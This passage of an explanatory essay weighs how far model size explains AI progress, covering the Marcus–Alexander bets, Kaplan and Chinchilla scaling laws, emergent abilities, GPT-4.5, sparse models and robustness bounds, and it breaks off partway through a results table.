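Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4's physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. The bet would apply only if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and GPT-4 had basically the same architecture as GPT-3, with more data. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus and Davis to find the failures.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that the model correctly answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's first post. These were only the prompts Alexander had selected, and they had been on the internet for months or years, so several commenters suspected that GPT-4 had seen them in training. One replied that the published versions mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, which wouldn't obviously teach a model the right ones, though OpenAI could have added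 correct answers deliberately. Another reworded a couple of examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Memorization therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a couple of examples can't rule it out.

Marcus would probably have won his bet on the number of failures. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) called the improvement over the previous model "genuinely impressive", but he gave GPT-4 21 varied reasoning problems and argued from its answers that it deserved great scepticism. Like the 2020 tests, this was a qualitative study of hard problems, so it shows how the model can fail but not how often.

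The other condition of the bet would have been impossible to check, because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, architecture or training data. Marcus complained that this left outsiders unable to explain its success or predict its failures. He was right, and the complaint applies to both sides. Without knowing how much larger GPT-4 was or what else had changed, outsiders can't conclude from its success on the 15 prompts that size fixed them, or from its remaining failures that size can't fix those.

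Tests with a fixed set of questions at least allow a comparison over time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3 scored 9% and the best model since then 95%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-3 175B (davinci)*. On HellaSwag, the test of story endings, the scores were 78% and 95%. These gains are far too large to come from retesting failures. But developers changed almost everything about how they train models over those years, and the questions have been public for much of that time.

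### The bet on composing images

Alexander made a bet about image generators with a commenter called Vitor. In 2022 DALL-E 2 could draw all the objects in a request but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut when the request was for lipstick on a fox. Getting this right is called compositionality, because the meaning of a request depends on how its parts fit together. Vitor thought that DALL-E 2 failed because it had no world model, and that fixing this would be as hard as building a general intelligence. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix it.

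Alexander (2025) sets out the terms of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. There were five prompts, one of which asked for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. For each prompt, the best image generator available on June 1, 2025 would make ten pictures, and the prompt counted as solved if at least one picture was correct in every detail. Alexander needed three of the five to win. The stake was $100, and Branwen would settle any disagreement.

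Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander gave Google's Imagen three out of five and announced that he had won. He took the result as some evidence that scaling and normal progress are enough for gains in compositionality. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. After readers protested, Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had its staff check the pictures. They accepted only the cat, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

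| Date | Image generator | Prompts solved, of 5 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander and Branwen |

By the deadline, ChatGPT 4o had solved all five prompts, each on its first attempt. Branwen, who is not neutral about scaling, agreed that Alexander had won and accepted that a slightly orange basketball was red, given the picture's yellow tint. Vitor also conceded, but said that Alexander had behaved badly. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander apologized for adjusting the terms and for announcing and retracting his victory without consulting Vitor.

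The result counts against Vitor's prediction that this would need something close to general intelligence. It is weaker evidence that size made the difference. DALL-E 2 started with random noise and gradually turned it into a picture, whereas 4o produces an image piece by piece, with the same kind of network that writes its text. So 4o isn't the larger but otherwise unchanged model that Alexander predicted in 2022, and OpenAI hasn't published its parameter count.

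The day after Alexander's announcement, Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet, but not that AI had mastered compositionality. Marcus had asked 4o for five figures on a stage, in order, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He also suspected that the bet's five prompts had entered the training data, since they had been public for three years. Alexander answered that 4o succeeds on new prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus's own testing supports this, because 4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball on top.

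So memorized prompts don't explain the win, and the remaining failures come from harder requests. Marcus's picture needs five figures in the right order, most of them with features that contradict nearly every photograph of such a person or animal. Alexander had found the same limit when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared the model to a person who hears a long request once and can't remember all of it. He expected models to overcome this limit by drawing one part at a time and checking the request. He admitted that he couldn't prove the comparison and that the model, unlike the person, can access the request throughout. Marcus predicted that failures evident to a teenager would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models.

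### Alexander's forecasts

In 2022 Alexander also assigned probabilities to several forecasts, including two for 2030. He gave a 97% chance that by then there would be a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better than those of 2022. That has happened, since Marcus later called GPT-4 a huge advance. He gave a 66% chance that a model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps by beating a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's. Today's leading models would probably pass on short written questions of that kind. A formal comparison with ten-year-olds would be easy to run, but people could still disagree about what counts as "few or no embarrassing errors."

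His other forecasts concern whatever system most people eventually agree is a general intelligence. They build on one another, so subtracting them gives four separate possibilities.

| How general intelligence arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| From deep learning, with no further fundamental change | 40% |
| From deep learning, with a fundamental change other than adding symbols by hand | 26% |
| From deep learning, with symbolic systems that people deliberately add | 24% |
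| Not from deep learning in any important way | 10% |

Alexander therefore thought that scaling alone would probably not be enough, and he gave Marcus's kind of hybrid about a one-in-four chance. He disagreed with Marcus less than their exchange over grape juice suggests. Today's reasoning models are hard to place in either the first row or the second because people disagree about whether training them counts as scaling.

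## How much can come from parameter count alone

Alexander compared only two models, which is too few to show how fast language models improve as they grow. Researchers have measured how loss changes with size across hundreds of models. Loss falls smoothly as parameters increase, but the gains shrink quickly unless the developer also adds training text.

### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which presented GPT-3 four months later. They found that loss follows a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as the other two aren't in short supply:

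$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\alpha_C}$$

- $L$ is the loss, measured with natural logarithms.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only represent tokens and their positions.
- $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data.
- $C$ is the training compute, assuming that the developer spends it as efficiently as possible.
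- $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ are constants that fit the curves to the measurements. They depend on how the software cuts text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.
- $\alpha_N$, $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_C$ are exponents that set how quickly the loss falls. Their measured values are about 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050.

These exponents are small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, a 5% reduction. Increasing the parameters tenfold reduces the loss by 16%.

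Two other findings made increasing size look like the best use of money. The shape of a network hardly mattered, since a model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Larger models also learned more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised developers to use most of any extra compute to add parameters. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text.

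"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that returns diminish if either the model or the dataset grows while the other stays fixed, and never claimed that more parameters alone would be enough. It estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text.

GPT-3 extended the compute trend by two orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from it. Other developers then built larger models but used about the same amount of training text. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens or fewer.

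### Why Chinchilla moved effort to data

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the large language models of the time were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes with each. Under a fixed budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, and the researchers tracked how that size changed as the budget grew.

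All three methods suggested that parameters and text should grow at roughly the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. This became a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every model, so losses measured partway through a run were worse than those from a shorter run with a schedule matched to its length. Many of their models were also small, with under 100 million parameters.

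DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. It also did better than Gopher on most of the other tests, but worse in four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

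A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which has led developers to use even more data per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. If millions of people will use a model, making it smaller and training it on more data than the rule suggests can cost less overall. Meta trained LLaMA-7b on about 150 tokens per parameter.

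### Ten times the parameters or ten times the text

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that separates the effects of parameters and text:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ and $D$ are again parameters and tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people could continue most sentences in several ways. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these penalties, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink. The published values are $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

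$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{(1.75\times10^{11})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(3\times10^{11})^{0.28}}\approx1.69+0.06+0.25=2.00$$

The penalty for limited text is about four times the penalty for limited parameters. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the 0.06.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's size | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 | 2.01 |
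| Ten times the parameters | 1.75 trillion | 300 billion | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited parameters | Unlimited | 300 billion | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| Ten times the text | 175 billion | 3 trillion | 1.88 | 1.93 |

Training a model with ten times the parameters takes about as much compute as training the original on ten times the text, so the comparison is fair. But the model with more parameters would cost about ten times as much to run.

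The last column uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). They recovered 240 of DeepMind's measurements from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the original formula fitted them poorly. DeepMind's paper had rounded its constants too much, and the software that fitted them had stopped too early, as DeepMind's researchers later confirmed. At Chinchilla's scale, the constants as published imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself.

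The correction doesn't change the order of the four results, but it narrows the advantage of adding text over adding parameters. Ten times the text lowers the loss 3.6 times as much as ten times the parameters with the published constants, and 2.3 times as much with the corrected ones. The correction also reverses another comparison. Under the published formula, Chinchilla would have a slightly lower loss (1.937) than an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens (1.941), but under the corrected formula the infinite model has the lower loss, at 1.949 against 1.974.

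The 20-to-1 rule has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

These losses are estimates from a formula that DeepMind fitted to its own text and to models of up to about 16 billion parameters. The 2.00 is not a measured loss for GPT-3, and the row for unlimited parameters extrapolates far beyond the data. The more reliable conclusion is that further parameters add little once a model is large for the amount of text it has seen.

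### Emergent abilities

We can't tell from a fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.97 which additional questions a model will get right. An obvious mistake can barely affect the average loss, as in the example of Janelle's pronoun. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as the loss falls gradually.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. A training method can also be emergent, since training on written instructions made models of up to 8 billion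 parameters worse and helped only much larger ones.

Their most relevant example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause might be its architecture, which processes text in only one direction, or its training objective. But Google's PaLM kept the same basic design, and its score jumped between the 62-billion-parameter and 540-billion-parameter versions. Judging by the training compute, both versions were trained on roughly 800 billion tokens, so the improvement came with more parameters and compute but not more text.

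This is some of the best evidence that parameter count alone can help, because the model's developers had suggested the method was at fault. But it is only one test, and a model that beats chance can still be far from reliable.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. The arithmetic is the same as in janus's 100-token task. If successively larger models get each digit of a five-digit sum right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, but only a perfect answer counts, they score 3%, 17% and 59%. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit instead, the ability to add improved gradually, Quanta Magazine reported. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that larger models perform better, but that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater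 than the sum of its parts".

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks, they found that the probability models assigned to the right answers rose with size before their scores did. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where small errors can't accumulate over a long answer. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks whose scores still jumped when answers could earn partial credit, including questions about the periodic table and writing out words from phonetic symbols.

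More recent work suggests that chance also plays a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks trained to add and then tested on longer sums than they had seen. At many sizes, networks that differed only in random starting values and the order of training examples fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that did badly. A researcher who trains one network at each size may therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on luck.

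*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports something similar in language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size. An ability appeared abruptly when a model happened to learn which earlier tokens to use for the task. Larger models are more likely to succeed, as Springer and Kenyon suggested for the Game of Life. The models in these experiments are very small by current standards, so luck may matter less for the largest ones.

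The scoring method can't explain every sudden change. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that some behaviours switch back and forth during training even when researchers measure probabilities directly, while scores on ten common datasets stay stable. A model can apparently lose a way of solving a problem as well as gain one.

Some researchers now call an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, a proposal described in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). By this definition, a small model trained on a lot of text could acquire the same ability as a larger one trained on less. This definition fits Chinchilla's results better than a parameter threshold does.

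Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right that many of the well-known jumps in ability as models grew were artefacts of scoring, and that finer measurements would have shown progress earlier. But a user who needs every digit of a sum to be correct still experiences a jump. Scaling laws predict the loss well, but they don't predict when an ability will become reliable enough to use.

### Branwen's numerical forecasts

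Branwen made two numerical forecasts in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. One used the compute trend that Brown and colleagues had fitted to GPT-3 and smaller models:

$$L=2.57\times C^{-0.048}$$

Here $C$ is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each about $8.6\times10^{19}$ operations. GPT-3 took 3,640, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. With 1,000 times as much compute, it gives 1.24, which is 28% lower.

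He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss of about 3.3, but he calculated GPT-2's loss with base-2 logarithms, whereas GPT-3's uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the fall to 1.73 was about a quarter. The mistake makes his argument look weaker than it was. He asked what a further 30% fall might bring if a 50% fall had brought so much, but the forecast fall was slightly larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

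GPT-4.5 probably reached the compute he had in mind. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* estimates that compute increased roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable loss for GPT-4.5, so outsiders can't check the figure of 1.24.

The Chinchilla formula gives a more modest forecast than Branwen's, mainly because it includes $E$, the unavoidable loss, which Branwen's leaves out. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that their curves must flatten eventually. Training with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute at 20 tokens per parameter would mean about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. The loss would fall by about 11% with the published constants and 7% with the corrected ones. Even the 7% fall would remove nearly three quarters of the avoidable loss.

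Branwen's other forecast was that benchmarks such as WinoGrande "would fall by 10t parameters", a guess he made by looking at the graphs. WinoGrande asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, so random guessing scores 50%. Hoffmann and colleagues give the scores of four models that had no examples in the prompt:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | WinoGrande score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 70.2% |
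| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 70.1% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 73.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 74.9% |

A model with three times GPT-3's parameters scored less than three points above GPT-3. Chinchilla, the smallest model, scored highest, with two fifths of GPT-3's parameters. OpenAI later reported 87.5% for GPT-4 with a few examples in the prompt, so scores did keep rising, as Branwen expected. But OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from parameters.

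### Total and active parameters

Language models passed a trillion parameters soon after GPT-3, mostly by becoming sparse. After Switch-C, Google built GLaM, which has 1.2 trillion. Fedus and colleagues reported that their Switch models learned about four times as fast as T5-XXL, so adding parameters can help even when it adds little computation. But Hoffmann and colleagues noted that the benefit seems to shrink as models get larger.

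Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, illustrates the difference between total and active parameters. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion, or about one in 21, are active for any given token. The total determines how much memory the model needs and limits how much information it can store. The active number largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes. By that measure, Mistral Large 4 does less than a third as much work per token as GPT-3, although it has six times as many parameters.

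The Chinchilla formula treats $N$ as the size of a dense model, so neither the total nor the active parameter count of a sparse model can simply go into it. DeepSeek-R1 has about 37 billion active parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about 30 billion out of about a trillion. A commenter under *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* guessed that, for these models, being so much sparser than GPT-4.5 was worth about as much as doubling their training compute. If that is right, inactive parameters are useful but a poor substitute for a larger dense model.

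Anyone can count the parameters of a model that has been released for others to run, but most figures for closed models are guesses. GPT-4 was rumoured in 2023 to have about 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed. Outsiders also infer size from prices, but those depend on hardware and profit margins as well. Claims that a closed model succeeded because it has trillions of parameters therefore often rely on a parameter count that isn't publicly known.

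### The test case of GPT-4.5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model so far. The company said that more pretraining had given the model broader knowledge and made it less likely to invent facts. OpenAI hadn't trained it to reason step by step, so it is the closest public test of what a much larger pretraining run can do by itself. The data and training methods also changed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

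By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 answered about 62% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, a cheaper model. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 37% and GPT-4o scored 9%, but o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model, scored 87%. The larger pretraining run helped with mathematics, but much less than training a model to reason did. GPT-4.5's advantage in factual knowledge fits Branwen's view that models learn facts before they learn to reason.

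Whether GPT-4.5 was a disappointment depends on the comparison. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's compute, and it matched or beat that trend. The estimate applies a trend from one company's models to another's, but it is evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped working.

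GPT-4.5 could be as good as the scaling trend predicted and still be a bad purchase, because customers compared it with other products. It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, or 15 and 10 times the GPT-4o prices listed in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

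Each main GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, and continuing that pattern would have required about $10^{27}$ operations for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the total probably fell instead, though the exact numbers are uncertain. It attributes this to OpenAI using a smaller model and putting more effort into post-training, the training that follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning. Post-training takes less compute with a smaller model, because the model has to generate every attempt that the training scores.

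Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again and did not conclude that scaling had ended. OpenAI's choice shows that in 2025 an extra dollar improved models more when spent on post-training than on size. That can change, since further gains from each method become more expensive after developers have made the easiest ones.

### What recent progress came from

Developers rarely publish how much each factor contributed to a model's improvement, so outsiders must compare models that differ in several ways at once. The commenter on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 estimated that each took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations to pretrain, and that GPT-4.5 took 100 to 200 times as many. After adjusting for sparsity and the amount of text, the commenter still estimated that GPT-4.5 had 70 to 140 times as much effective compute. Yet R1, with its reasoning training, became a serious competitor to models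 from much richer companies. Better methods can evidently make up for a large shortfall in pretraining on some tasks.

The extra pretraining still has value. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* says that pretraining accounted for the large jumps in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, and suggests that the next push may go into reinforcement learning, which would need better practice tasks and far more of them.

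Reinforcement learning builds on what pretraining achieved, so there may be no single correct way to divide the credit for a model's performance between them. In an invented example, a small pretrained model scores 10% on a test and a large one scores 30%. After the same reinforcement learning, they score 40% and 90%. The larger pretraining run adds 20 points if we measure before reinforcement learning and 50 points if we measure afterwards. Computation per answer complicates this further, because a model that has learned to reason gains more from extra computation than one that hasn't.

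Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that in 2024 most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, rather than to the training runs that produced its models or to answering users. Larger data centres therefore help companies partly by letting them try more ideas. This benefit of scale improves models through better methods rather than more parameters.

### The limits of text and money

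Hoffmann and colleagues estimated what it would take to train larger dense models in the most efficient way:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

A model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the training text, and so about 100 times the compute. By the estimates above, a dense model with a trillion parameters would have taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5. One with ten trillion would take 20 to 45 times as much as GPT-4.5.

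Finding enough training text is also a problem at that size. Hoffmann and colleagues' training data figures imply that DeepMind's whole collection held about 2.4 trillion tokens. A trillion-parameter model would need nine times that amount, and a ten-trillion-parameter model about 90 times. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, a fourteenth of what the largest model in the table would need.

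Developers who run short of text can repeat it, but DeepMind's formula assumes mostly new text and doesn't show how much training on the same text a second or third time helps. They can also generate synthetic data, which Sutton considers a mistake, or select better text. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if their quality was high. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which better text shifted the ideal balance between data and parameters back towards parameters, so careful selection may relieve some of the shortage.

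None of these methods helps much with situations that people have hardly ever written about. Extra parameters let a model make better use of its training text, such as the recipes that mix cranberry and grape juice, but they can't supply observations missing from it, which is LeCun's objection to learning from text alone.

Hardware also limits scale. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single computer cluster had enough capacity to train GPT-4.5, so the company had to use several. He said he would most want fault tolerance for another tenfold increase, because breakdowns become more frequent as a run uses more machines.

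## Whether larger models are more robust

A larger model usually scores higher on average, but its average score doesn't show whether its answers stay correct when the form of a question changes slightly. A theorem from 2021 gives one reason to think that robustness requires size. But in measurements on language models, size helps a great deal with some kinds of changes to the input and hardly at all with others.

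### The universal law of robustness

If two images of a handwritten digit differ by a few faint pixels, a robust network should give nearly the same output for both. The Lipschitz constant measures this. It is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

Suppose the output runs from −1 for one label to 1 for another. If the constant is 2, moving the input by 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.02. If it is 200, the same movement could change the output by as much as 2, which is enough to go from one label to the other.

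Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network too small for its data can't keep this constant low. Take n training examples, each described by d numbers, and a network with p parameters. With high probability, any such network that fits the examples better than their noise should allow satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

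Here σ² is the noise level, ε is how far the network's average squared error falls below it, and the sign ≳ leaves out constants and logarithms. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The examples are independent of one another.
- The labels contain noise, so even someone who knew the true relationship would make errors, with an average squared size of σ².
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
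- A small change to the parameters changes the network's outputs only slightly, and no parameter is enormous.

If n and d stay fixed, a hundredfold rise in p lowers the bound tenfold, because √100 = 10. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Without the factor ε/σ, the bound is 28 for a network with 60,000 parameters and 2.8 for one with 6 million. It reaches 1 at nd parameters, or about 47 million. Fitting n examples generally takes only about n parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes d times as many.

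The proof starts with a single function, chosen before seeing the data, and random labels of 1 and −1. Isoperimetry prevents a smooth function from being near 1 on a large share of the inputs and near −1 on another large share. The chance that the function matches all n labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, where L is its Lipschitz constant. A network with p parameters can represent only about $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is at most the product, $e^{p-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the bound.

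### Estimates for real images

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an earlier experiment, in which other researchers trained networks of several sizes to resist small changes to MNIST images. Accuracy on altered images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Most arrangements of 784 pixels don't look like digits, so the effective dimension of the data is much lower than 784. If it is between 15 and 150, the law suggests that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. This estimate is rough, but it is closer to the experimental results than the old rule of one parameter per example.

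For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning suggested that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. At the time, networks trained to be robust on ImageNet had between 100 million and a billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that these networks might have fallen short simply because they were too small, but they called the comparison highly speculative.

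The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they took to be about a hundredth of the number of pixels. They also cite a published estimate of only about 40, which would put the requirement at 560 million parameters. Existing networks already had that many, although they explain that the dimension relevant to the theorem could be higher. The estimate also depends on the constants in the bound. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) rederives the bound with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 that also appears in the original. At nd parameters, the proof therefore shows only that the Lipschitz constant can't be lower than some value of 1/512 or less, which is too small to matter in practice. Using the law to calculate how many parameters a network needs assumes that the true factor is close to 1.

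### Why size is necessary but not sufficient

The theorem rules out small, smooth networks under its assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that a large network will be smooth. Training might produce one that isn't, even when a smooth one exists.

A smooth function can also perform poorly on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke show that their bound is nearly the best possible by describing a function with n(d + 1) parameters that fits every training example smoothly. It has a small bump at each example, with the right label at the top, and outputs zero everywhere else. This function is a clear example of Marcus's list of cases, since it resists small changes to the examples it has stored but has learned nothing about any others.

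A large network isn't always necessary either, because the law doesn't apply if a developer stops training once the error reaches the noise level. The law still applies to a small network trained to copy a large one.

The theorem applies only loosely to language models. In the Chinchilla formula, the unavoidable loss of 1.69 corresponds to the noise, and a model of GPT-3's size has a loss of about 2.00. Ordinary pretraining therefore seems to stop before the law takes effect, though a model trained repeatedly on a small dataset could pass that point. Text also breaks the theorem's assumption of independence, since each token depends on those before it. In addition, the theorem assumes that a model outputs a single number, while a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

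Mathematicians have relaxed several of these conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions of the law without assuming isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions* covers networks with several outputs and data in which each item depends on the last. Measuring distance between inputs remains a problem, however. Changing "now" to "not" alters one letter and can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A robust language model should therefore change its answer after some small edits and keep it after others, but a low Lipschitz constant helps only with keeping it.

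### Errors planted in a solution

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to finish each solution. They then corrupted the opening steps in one of five ways and asked again, using 100 problems for each kind of corruption. They measured robustness as accuracy after the corrupted start divided by accuracy after the correct one, so a score of 1 means the corruption did not change accuracy. The slope is the gain in this score for each tenfold increase in model size.

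| Corruption | Average loss of accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic error | 18.0 points | 0.194 |
| A quantity converted to another unit | 8.6 points | 0.065 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 points | 0.031 |
| A false claim about what the problem's author thinks | 2.8 points | 0.026 |
| Superfluous steps | 0.4 points | 0.006 |

Model size strongly affected whether models recovered from arithmetic errors. In one problem, the corrupted start contained the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. On a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the figure, described the mistake as a typo and reached the correct answer.

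Ministral 3B, the smallest model, kept 94% of its accuracy with superfluous steps, so larger models had almost no room to improve. The tiny slope is therefore not evidence that scaling failed. The results for units are harder to interpret because many of the questions don't specify a unit. A model that gives the right length of time in seconds can be marked wrong if the expected answer is in another unit.

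The benefit for arithmetic errors also comes almost entirely from the low end of the range. These are the eight models whose developers have published their sizes:

| Model | Parameters (active) | Correct start | Arithmetic error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 80% | 22% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 95% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 96% | 61% | 0.64 |
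| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 98% | 69% | 0.70 |
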